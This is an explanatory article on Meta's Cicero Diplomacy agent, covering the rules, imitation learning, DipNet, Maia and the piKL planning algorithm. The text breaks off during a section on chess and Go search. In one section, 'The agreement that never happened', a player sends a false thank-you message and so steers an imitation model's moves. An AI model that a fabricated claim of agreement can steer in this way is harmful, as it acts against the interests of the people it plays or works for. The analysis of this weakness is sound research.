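# Cicero: imitation, planning and honesty in Meta's Diplomacy agent

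## The game of Diplomacy and the problem it sets for a learning program

Cicero, a program built by researchers at Meta, plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in written English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) reported that it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online league. Cicero learned from records of human games how people move and write to one another. Its makers then added a planning algorithm that looks for better moves without straying far from human habits. The system raises the questions of what the imitation achieved alone, what the planning added, and how honest Cicero was toward the people it dealt with.

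Programs had already beaten top players at chess, Go and poker. Talk has no value in those games, because the players have nothing to offer each other. But Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, has no dice, and a player rarely makes much progress without help from the others.

### The rules

Seven players each take one European power from the years before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet, on the board. Russia starts with four centers and the other powers with three, which leaves twelve without an owner. Players usually capture these within the first few moves, and after that they can gain centers only by taking them from each other. A player who holds 18 centers wins outright.

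Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. A turn begins with talks, which players mostly hold in private and in pairs. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything, and no agreement binds them, even a written one. After the talks, everyone secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, when players build or remove units to match the number of centers they own.

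A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. All units have the same strength, and a region has room for only one. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same region, neither gets in, which players call a standoff. A lone unit also fails when it attacks another lone unit, so attackers need support. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to that of another unit, which may belong to another player. The supporting unit must be able to reach the contested region itself.

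Suppose France has an army in Belgium, Germany has an army in Holland, and England has a fleet in the North Sea. The three regions border one another. If France orders its army into Holland and the German army holds, the attack fails because each side has a strength of one. If England also orders "NTH S BEL - HOL", which means the North Sea fleet supports the move from Belgium to Holland, the attack has a strength of two and succeeds. The German army must then retreat or leave the board, and France owns Holland if its army is still there after the fall turn.

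France could not have done this alone, because it has no second unit next to Holland. England has used its fleet's move to help France and will want something in return, perhaps a promise about next year. France has to judge whether England will give the support. England might instead move its fleet into Holland, in which case three equal units block one another, or support the German army, which would then defend with a strength of two. If Germany suspects the plan, it can use a fleet in Denmark to attack the North Sea, which cancels the English support even if the attack fails. No player sees the others' orders until it is too late to change their own.

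Diplomacy with free private conversation is called full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press variant, players only submit orders, but they can still use those orders to communicate. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) notes that players can declare war by lining up units on a border, or offer an alliance with an unrequested support order. The paper also compares the variants using an archive of more than 150,000 human games. With or without conversation, about one support order in seven went to another player's unit. That support decided the outcome, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without it, 23.6% of the time in games with private talks and 7.7% of the time in games with none. People apparently offer help just as readily without talking, but it is about three times as likely to matter when they can arrange it beforehand. The players chose which variant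 to play, so some of the gap may reflect who prefers which game.

### Scoring

Most games end with nobody at 18 centers, and players then need some way to divide the result. In Cicero's games play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, according to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. An outright winner took 100% and everyone else nothing. Otherwise each player's score was proportional to the square of the centers they held:

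$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of centers that player $i$ owns, and the sum runs over all seven players. If a game ends with five survivors on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25 and 25, which add up to 250. The leader gets 100/250, or 40%, the runner-up 25.6%, the third player 14.4% and the last two 10% each. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%, so the player with six centers has scored about average.

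Squaring gives larger powers a disproportionate share of the score. In the example, the leader has twice as many centers as the weakest survivors but four times their score. Squaring also makes a player's score depend on how the others divide the remaining centers. If the other 24 centers were spread evenly over six opponents, the leader's ten centers would be worth 51%. A leader therefore has a reason to help weak players against strong ones.

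### Why practice against oneself is not enough

In Diplomacy, an action is the full set of orders that one player gives in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with three units has about 17,600 possible actions, and a player with fifteen has more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Good actions can be very rare. In one position from the same paper, exactly two Austrian actions would have dislodged a French unit from a key region, and a program guessing at random would have found one of them about once in a million tries.

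A program that cannot list all its options must learn which ones to consider. It does this by learning a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Researchers usually pair the policy with a value function, a model that estimates each player's expected final score from a position. The program can then judge a move by the position it leads to, without playing the game to the end.

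There are two main ways to learn a policy. One is behavioral cloning, or imitation, which trains a model to predict what people did in recorded games and then uses its predictions to choose actions. The other is self-play, in which the program plays many games against copies of itself and shifts toward whatever scored well. Self-play needs no human examples, and many of the famous victories of game-playing programs relied on it.

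Self-play succeeds in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, for a mathematical reason. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against any opponent, because the opponent cannot gain by switching to another strategy. A game may have several equilibria, but Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that in this class of games they all consist of such safe strategies, so it doesn't matter which one the training finds. Given enough computing power and memory, the right self-play algorithm can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game without any human opponents or examples.

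Scores in Diplomacy also add up to a constant, 100%, but seven players share it, so the guarantee no longer holds. Two of them can both gain at the expense of the other five if they coordinate. There are usually many ways to do that, and each works only if both players choose the same one.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) defines a convention, following the philosopher David Lewis, as "a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives". Driving on the right is an example, because driving on the left would work equally well but nobody gains by switching alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich simulated this on a small scale with ten agents that had to cross a grid to reach their goals without colliding. Some training runs settled on one side of the road and some on the other. Agents did well with the partners they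 had trained with, but worse with agents from a run that had settled on the opposite side.

More self-play would not have helped, because an agent that already does as well as it can with copies of itself can't tell from its score that everyone else drives on the other side. The agents learned the right convention when Lerer and Peysakhovich supplemented self-play with a few observations of the group the agents were about to join, although these were too few to teach good driving by imitation alone.

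Language is the clearest case, because any assignment of words to meanings works as long as both sides share it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program trained from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Something similar had happened in earlier experiments, where negotiating programs completed their tasks together in a language that people could not interpret. The difficulty remains even without language. A self-play agent that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy did badly among human-like players in the seven-player no-press game.

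Self-play comes with no guarantee of success, but it can still work. Self-play without human data was enough for superhuman six-player poker, perhaps because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. Researchers have also made progress in Overcooked, a video game in which partners share a kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a program that practiced with a varied population of self-play partners and coordinated better with people than earlier methods did. Brown and colleagues had granted that varied partners can work in Overcooked, but objected that no population could be varied enough to cover something like language, where the number of equally good codes is enormous.

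The newest results come from general language models. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, used a harder version of Overcooked. In one of its simpler kitchens, ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 points with their own training partner and 36 with a partner from a separate run. In some other kitchens, their average with a partner from a separate run fell below zero. The researchers then asked language models to write a policy as program code and improve it through trial games with a copy of itself. The policies GPT-6 Astra wrote scored 198 with their own partner and 191 with one from a separate run. These models had no recordings of human players to copy, but they had learned from a great deal of human writing, which may be why separate runs settle on the same obvious choices. Partners in Overcooked also share the same goal, whereas allies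 in Diplomacy expect to turn against each other eventually.

Meta's team had no such models in 2022 and took its conventions from human games. Imitation has an obvious drawback, which is that it copies people's mistakes along with their customs. The team wanted a program that could depart from human play where this paid, but not so far that human partners would stop understanding it. That requires a measure of how far one policy has moved from another, and the one they used is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

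$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the program's policy assigns to action $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitation policy assigns to it. Suppose people in some position support their neighbor 80% of the time and attack the neighbor 20% of the time. A policy with the same proportions has a divergence of zero. A policy that always attacks has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6. If people attacked only once in a thousand games, that policy's divergence would be about 6.9. A planner penalized in proportion to the divergence can therefore shift among the actions people commonly take with little penalty, but incurs a large one for choosing actions they almost never take.

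### The parts of Cicero

Cicero joins four components. The first is a model trained to imitate human moves, which estimates from the board and the conversations so far how likely each player is to choose each action. A planner starts from those estimates and weighs them against the scores that a value function predicts, with a penalty for departing from human play. It produces a forecast of what the others will do and an action for Cicero. That action and the one Cicero would like from the player it is writing to make up the intent, which goes to a language model trained on messages from human games. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would damage Cicero's prospects. Cicero plans again each time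 it sends or receives a message, so a conversation can change its plan and therefore what it writes next. When the time for talking runs out, Cicero plays the action it computed last.

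## What imitation of human play achieves alone

Cicero learned to imitate people from records of games on webDiplomacy.net, a website where people play Diplomacy. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues used 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included the players' conversations. Those conversations contain 12,901,662 messages, or about 320 per game. The other 85,000 or so games have no messages but still show every player's orders. Before releasing the records to Meta, webDiplomacy removed the account identities and used a program to redact personal details.

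### How a model learns moves from the records

The records contain the situation on each turn and the orders the players then submitted. Cicero's model of human moves is a language model, so the team wrote both as text. The input lists the units and supply centers, recent orders, the messages one player has sent and received, and some facts about the game. The target is a list of orders such as "A BUD GAL; A GAL SIL", which sends one army from Budapest to Galicia and another from Galicia to Silesia.

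Training adjusts the model so that it gives the orders people actually chose as high a probability as possible. In practice it minimizes this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_k \ln p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_k$ is the $k$-th piece of the order list, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the pieces before it. If the model gave a person's choice a probability of 50%, that choice adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 1% it adds 4.6. The probability of each piece depends on the earlier ones, so the model can learn that a support order goes with the move it supports. But the formula doesn't include the result of the game, so a blunder that lost the game counts as much as the move that won it.

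The records mix good players with bad ones. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown and colleagues describe a simple way of favoring the good ones. They calculated an Elo rating for each account, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and changes more when the result is a surprise. They sorted the ratings into five groups of roughly equal size and added the group number to the model's input. The model could then learn the map and the basic tactics from everybody's games, and also learn how the groups differ. When Cicero played, the team always set the number to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the top fifth of players.

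### DipNet

Imitation had already changed computer Diplomacy three years before Cicero, when DipNet, by Paquette and colleagues, became the first program to apply deep learning to a large collection of human games. Players negotiated privately in about two thirds of the archive's 156,468 games, but the archive did not include their messages, and DipNet plays only the no-press variant, in which players cannot exchange messages.

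DipNet starts with a description of each region and of the previous turn's orders. It then mixes each region's description with those of its neighbors 16 times, so that Munich's description, for example, reflects what is happening around it. Eight rounds worked about as well, perhaps because no two places on the map are more than eight steps apart. DipNet then picks legal orders one unit at a time, working roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right, which keeps neighboring units close together in the sequence.

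On games held back from training, DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when the researchers supplied the player's real orders for the preceding units, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for those units. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. An untrained network restricted to legal orders did so 4.2% of the time, which suggests that some turns offer very little choice, but 23.5% is still high for a game with thousands of possible actions on an ordinary turn.

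The strongest opponent available was Albert, a hand-written program that estimates each order's chance of success and keeps track of which powers it can trust. One copy of DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won outright in 28.9% of 208 games. One Albert playing against six copies of DipNet won 5.8% of 278 games and was eliminated in 81.3%. Seven equally strong players would each win at most one game in seven on average, or 14.3%, so DipNet was clearly better, even though it had been given no instructions about strategy.

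DipNet was less cooperative than the human players it imitated, however. It gave 7.4% of its support orders to other players' units, about half the human share, although its help decided the outcome slightly more often than human help does in no-press games. Paquette and colleagues also tried to improve DipNet through self-play. The new version did better against copies of the old one than the old one did against copies of the new, but the share of its support for other players that decided the outcome fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Self-play would be expected to cause this loss of human conventions in this kind of game.

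All of DipNet's opponents in these tests were programs, and the hand-written ones were weak. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) later drew the seven players of each game at random from a pool of eight newer and older agents. DipNet averaged a score of 3.7%, about a quarter of an equal share. A newer imitation policy with several technical improvements averaged 7.9%. Agents that added search to imitation took most of the rest.

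### When a clone is weaker than its sources, and when it is stronger

One might expect an imitation model, or clone, to play about as well as the people it copies. Whether it does depends partly on how it turns its predictions into moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from an idealized case in which $k$ players contribute equally to the data and the clone learns their behavior perfectly. It then plays each move exactly as often as the group does. If $R(f_i)$ is the average result of player $i$'s policy, and $\bar f$ is the clone's, then

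$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The clone is exactly average, and can't beat the best player in the group.

This changes if the clone favors its most likely moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A clone that copies these frequencies is right 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move, in effect taking a vote among the players it learned from, is right every time. A parameter called the temperature, $\tau$, allows settings in between. It raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, at 0.5 the right move in the example gets 73%, and near 0 it gets almost everything.

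The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If the 60% had all made the same mistake, the clone would make it every time and do worse in that position than the people it copied.

Chess is a good place to test this because every online player has a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine models, called Maia, to imitate human players. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating is around 1525. Maia receives the position and recent moves and plays the move it predicts is most likely for a person at that level, without looking ahead. It matches human moves about half the time, and each version does best near the level it was trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than ordinary chess engines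 did, which shows that many human mistakes are regular enough to learn.

The weakest version of Maia still plays much better than the players it learned from. They were rated around 1100, and Lichess has listed this version at 1502 in rapid games. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the available game points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging: players at this level make many mistakes, but the mistakes mostly differ from player to player, so choosing the most likely move avoids them.

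The advantage disappears at higher ratings. According to Jacob and colleagues, each stronger Maia improves by much less than the players it copies, and the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them. A shortage of examples probably isn't the reason, since a self-play program can go from random moves to superhuman chess in 12 million games. The pattern is the same in Go, where programs trained to imitate masters and top experts have not got past the middle of the expert range on online servers.

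Strong players probably calculate more. Someone who looks several moves ahead may find that an odd-looking sacrifice wins, but the game record shows only the sacrifice, not the calculation. A clone can learn that people sacrifice in similar positions, but it can't check whether the sacrifice still works when one pawn stands on a different square. This would also explain the exception that Jacob and colleagues found. The strongest Maia keeps up with the players it imitates only in bullet chess, where people have so little time that they must rely on intuition too.

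Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment. They trained language models on the written moves of Lichess games, without showing them the board or the rules, and capped the players' ratings in each training set. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The gains came from relatively few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where many players blunder.

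They attribute the third model's result to a lack of variety in its training data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They did find that moves varied less in the stronger training sets, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times. That leaves out most of the middle of the game, where calculation should matter most. The two explanations are compatible, and the bullet results suggest that lack of variety is not the only cause.

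Later work has studied other ways a model can outdo its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts who wrote about a made-up world. When each expert had 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, and taking the majority answer won't correct those. The model can still do better than any single source if people write more about the things they understand, because competent answers then outnumber the others on each subject. Abreu and colleagues add that a model might combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. Diplomacy data may also contain more competent play late in the game, since good players survive longer and so supply more of the examples.

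The chess results are mostly discouraging for Diplomacy. Telling the model to imitate the top fifth of players gives it better play to copy, but also moves it toward the skill level where averaging adds little and planning matters more. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effect they found only removes errors and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### The agreement that never happened

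Diplomacy adds a problem that chess does not have, because other players can manipulate a clone that reads their messages. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the clone plays England. Given the board and the conversations so far, it assigns about 94% probability to England carrying an army by sea to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. Russia would prefer that the army go to Belgium, so Russia writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the clone now assigns 85% probability to the convoy to Belgium.

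The clone has learned a real pattern. In human games, people thank each other for agreements mostly when there has been one, and a player who has agreed to a move usually makes it. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move. Some invented numbers show how strong the resulting correlation can be. Suppose the records contain 1,000 games that reached a similar position:

| | Games | Convoys to Belgium | Thank-you messages from Russia |
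|---|---|---|---|
| England had agreed to Belgium | 60 | 54 | 20 |
| England had not agreed | 940 | 6 | 1 |

England moves to Belgium in 6% of the 1,000 games. But of the 21 games with a thank-you message, 20 had a real agreement. If England kept nine in ten of those agreements, it moved to Belgium in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%. A model that learns to expect this move after a thank-you message therefore predicts well.

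The clone also receives the rest of the conversation, so in principle it could detect that England had never agreed. But training does little to teach it to check, because the thanks and the agreement nearly always appear together, and checking would have improved only one prediction in 21. Brown and colleagues offer this mix-up of cause and effect as a hypothesis. They did not test it separately, but it fits the numbers well.

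The error becomes harmful when the same model chooses England's moves. The prediction is usually right when both players are human, but Russia can now trigger the move to Belgium whenever it likes by typing the sentence. More and better records of the same kind would not fix this, because honest thanks would still outnumber false ones. The clone has no check on whether going to Belgium is good for England.

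The same weakness appeared on a larger scale in simulated games against six copies of an agent that chose both its moves and the subjects of its messages by imitation. Brown and colleagues found that a program's score against these agents depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, rather than on their content. People who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents treated anyone who wrote a lot as an ally.

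### Copying the average player's silence

Imitation can also weaken an agent's play when nobody is trying to exploit it. Cicero has to decide when to write as well as what to write, so the team trained a separate model on the human games to predict whether a player would send another message. But most people write too little. In the webDiplomacy records, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. Less experienced players often go a turn without contacting someone whose help they could have used, and a model trained on everyone's habits would do the same.

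The difference in message counts is only a correlation. People who care more about the game may both write more and play better, and sending more messages would not make a weak player strong. Still, a player who never asks for support will rarely get it at the right moment. The team therefore overrode imitation here with rules that made Cicero write more often, for instance whenever its plan involved another player's support.

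## Planning with a penalty for departing from human play

An imitation policy proposes moves without checking where they lead. In 2020 Meta's researchers added that check in SearchBot, a program for no-press Diplomacy. SearchBot considers only moves that people plausibly make, but it does not favor the more common ones among them. Cicero's planner, piKL, came a year later and added that preference.

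### SearchBot

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which uses an imitation policy and a value function trained on 46,148 human games. On each turn, SearchBot lists the actions with the highest probability under the imitation policy for each of the seven players, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with three units therefore gets 15 candidates out of about 17,600 possible actions.

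SearchBot evaluates a combination of seven actions by playing it on a simulated board, letting the imitation policy play everyone's next two or three turns, and then applying the value function to the resulting position. It looks for improvements only in the current turn and assumes that everyone, including itself, will play like the imitation policy afterwards.

An action's value depends on what the other six players do at the same moment, and they are choosing too. SearchBot handles this with regret matching, an algorithm that had already worked well in poker. It simulates hundreds or thousands of rounds in which all seven players draw an action from their current policies. After each round, it updates a number called the regret for every candidate:

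$$R_i^{t+1}(a) = R_i^t(a) + v_i(a, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i^t(a')\, v_i(a', a_{-i})$$

Here $v_i(a, a_{-i})$ is the score player $i$ would expect from action $a$, given the actions the other players drew in round $t$. The sum is the average score of the player's current policy against the same draws. Regret therefore grows for candidates that would have done better than the current policy. In the next round, each player chooses among the candidates with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to that regret. SearchBot draws the action it plays from its last-round policy, after 2 to 20 minutes of computing.

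Gray and colleagues also built a simpler program that assumes the other six players will follow the imitation policy and picks the best reply. Against six copies of the imitation policy, it scored 69.3%, while SearchBot scored 52.7%. But it scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six best-reply programs. The best-reply program does very well when its opponents play as predicted, and SearchBot does less well in that case but is better protected against opponents who think ahead.

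SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. Most of these games used a scoring rule that splits a draw equally among the survivors. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the average would have been 30.9%. The team fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the program was not quite the same throughout.

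A second test shows more directly what the search added. The top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention each played alone against six copies of a program. Their average scores were 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against Gray and colleagues' imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot, in 35 games per program. All of their score against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France. They played SearchBot last, so any practice effect should have raised their score against it.

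When one power was about to win and the others needed to unite to stop it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions, SearchBot's list of candidate actions contained none that could have prevented the loss. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a game that SearchBot played as Italy. He called its early attack on Vienna "just wrong against human players", but also thought the game looked like a human's, because most people play Italy badly.

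SearchBot uses human habits to choose candidate moves but then doesn't account for how common each one is, so the search can also override human custom for a very small gain. In a published run for the first turn of the game, the imitation policy gave a probability of 62% to Turkey's most popular opening and 25% to a version that sends an army to Armenia, next to the Russian center of Sevastopol. SearchBot estimated that these would earn Turkey 12.8% and 13.8% of the final score, respectively. After the search, their probabilities were 3% and 83%. The one-point difference in estimated score could easily be an error in the value function, but Russia will certainly notice an army in Armenia.

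### The penalty and the policy it produces

Jacob and colleagues kept the one-turn search and changed what each simulated player tries to maximize. In piKL, player $i$ has the utility

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, which the planner gets from imitation, and $\lambda_i$ is the anchor strength. The penalty applies to all seven simulated players. The planner thus produces a forecast of what the others will do, as well as an action for itself.

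It is easiest to see the effect when the value of each action is fixed. Write $Q(a)$ for that value, and define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \tau(a')\, e^{Q(a')/\lambda}$$

Substituting this into the utility and rearranging gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

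The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies the human probability of each action by $e^{Q/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Take a position with two reasonable actions. People choose the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 0.14 (14% of the final score) and the second 0.20. Copying people would give an expected score of 14.6%. The planner does the following:

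| Anchor strength (lambda) | Probability of the first action | Expected score | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 14.7% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 15.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 | 16.7% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 19.9% | 2.15 |

In general, if people choose one action $r$ times as often as another, the rarer one must be worth $\lambda \ln r$ more before the planner chooses both equally often. For a ratio of nine and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is 22 percentage points, which is more than an average player's score. At 0.001 it is about a fifth of a point, so the anchor matters only when actions are nearly equal in value. In the Turkish example, with SearchBot's values held fixed, a planner at 0.1 would still favor the popular opening by about two to one, while at 0.001 it would almost always move to Armenia.

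The values are not fixed in a real search, because they depend on the other players' policies. The planner therefore works in rounds again, in which all seven players draw actions. For each candidate it keeps $Q^{t-1}(a)$, the average score the action would have earned against the others' draws so far. The policy for round $t$, in the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, is

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

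$\kappa$ starts high, which evens out the probabilities so that the search tries many candidates. It shrinks toward zero over the rounds, and once it is negligible, the formula becomes the anchor probability times $e^{Q/\lambda}$, as before. The planner outputs the average of its policies over all the rounds because the players keep reacting to one another, so the policy in any single round may be an overreaction to recent draws.

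### What the mathematics guarantees with seven players

Jacob and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, the averaged policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most $D/\lambda$ in the limit of many rounds, where $D$ is the highest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1 and a lambda of 0.1, the bound is 10. This is a weak restriction, since even a policy that always plays an action the anchor plays one time in a thousand has a divergence of only 6.9.

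In practice the planner stays much closer to the anchor. The anchor itself carries no penalty, so for fixed values the planner departs from it only if the gain in expected score is at least as large as the penalty. The divergence therefore can't exceed the gain divided by lambda. If the best available gain is five percentage points, a lambda of 0.1 keeps the divergence below 0.5.

The second guarantee is about strength, and it holds only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the averaged policies come close to an equilibrium of the original game. The most a player could gain by switching to another policy is $\lambda \ln(1/\tau_{\min})$, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the anchor probability of the least likely candidate. If that probability is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.007 when lambda is 0.001 and 0.69 when lambda is 0.1, so a strong anchor can weaken play considerably.

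With seven players, the algorithm still ensures that nobody in the simulation would have done noticeably better, on average and after the penalty, by sticking to one policy throughout. The pattern of play across all players then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This guarantee applies to the players' combined play, and it can fail if each player independently follows their own average policy. For example, two simulated drivers might both keep left in half of the rounds and both keep right in the other half. They never collide, and neither would gain by committing to one side in advance. But each driver's average policy is an even split, so if both follow it independently, they end up on conflicting sides half the time.

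So the theory doesn't guarantee that the averaged policies of seven players will fit together, that people will play their part in whatever pattern the simulation reached, or that the agent will score well against people. Gray and colleagues had found that separate runs of the unpenalized search in Diplomacy mostly led to compatible policies, which is encouraging, but they measured this in simulated games. A human anchor should help because if nearly everyone in the records follows the same convention, such as keeping right, every run starts with a strong pull toward it.

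### What the search added and what the penalty added

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy with up to 30 candidate actions per player and 512 rounds of search. They measured how well it predicted individual orders in 226 human games it had not trained on, and how well it scored against other programs.

At a lambda of 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, but it played better. One copy of piKL playing against six copies of the imitation policy scored 21.1%, compared with the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong. Jacob and colleagues describe this as an improvement by a factor of 1.4.

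Weaker anchors gave much higher scores. The second column of the table shows the score of one planner playing against six imitation policies. The third shows its average score in the mixed pool of eight programs, including DipNet.

| Anchor strength (lambda) | Against six imitation policies | In the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
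| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

In the pool where piKL scored 32.9%, the imitation policy averaged 7.9%. A program that used regret matching with the same imitation policy and value function, but no penalty, averaged 31.3%. Adding search to imitation therefore raised the score by about 23 points, and adding the penalty raised it by less than two more. The second gain is uncertain because both search programs' scores have standard errors of 0.7 points. The evidence for a mild penalty is stronger in games against six imitation policies, where it raised the score from 46.5% to 52.7%. This makes sense if the penalty helps mainly by improving predictions of what human-like players will do.

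So most of the strength came from the search, and the penalty mainly kept play human-like. With the penalty set to 0.001, piKL predicted human orders about 6% better than unpenalized search and scored slightly higher. But no single setting was best at both predicting people and scoring. The planner that matched imitation at predicting people scored less than half as much in the pool as the strongest planner.

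All the opponents in these tests were programs and nobody could talk, so the results give little evidence of how much a human ally would mind an unusual move, or how much the penalty matters when a plan has to make sense to someone in conversation. The tests may also understate the value of human-like play, because several programs in the pool searched without any penalty.

### Not knowing what kind of player one faces

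Prediction and strength conflict partly because piKL uses the same lambda to forecast other people's moves and to choose the program's own. Realistic forecasts need a high lambda, which keeps moves close to human play, while choosing a move that scores well calls for a low one. People also differ, since some play out of habit while others calculate and will make an unusual move if it gains a center.

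Bakhtin and colleagues addressed both problems with a variant called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which replaces the single lambda with a probability distribution over lambdas. In each round of the search, every simulated player draws a lambda and acts on the policy for that value. One can think of each lambda as a type of player, and the distribution as the program's uncertainty about which type it faces. If the four values in the two-action example above were equally likely, the forecast for the first action would be the average of its four probabilities, or 57%.

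Mixing player types also makes the forecast less confident that players will avoid mistakes. Suppose an action is worth ten percentage points less than its alternative. At a lambda of 0.01, the planner divides the human odds of that action by about 22,000, which effectively removes it from the forecast. At 0.1, it divides them by only 2.7. If even a quarter of the simulated players have the higher lambda, the mistake keeps a realistic chance in the forecast, as it should with human opponents.

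Bakhtin and colleagues used this version in Diplodocus, a later no-press program. After the first turn, its search drew each player's lambda from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, but Diplodocus chose its own action with a lambda of 0.0001. The simulated opponents don't react to this choice of lambda because real opponents can't know about it. On the first turn, Diplodocus used stronger penalties in its search and chose its action with a lambda of 0.01, which made its openings more varied and more like human openings.

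### Better predictions in chess and Go

In Diplomacy the search made the program stronger without making it a better predictor of human orders than imitation. In chess and Go it did both. Jacob and colleagues combined the Maia models, which imitate chess players at particular ratings, with Monte Carlo tree search, the standard way of looking ahead in these games. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

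$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

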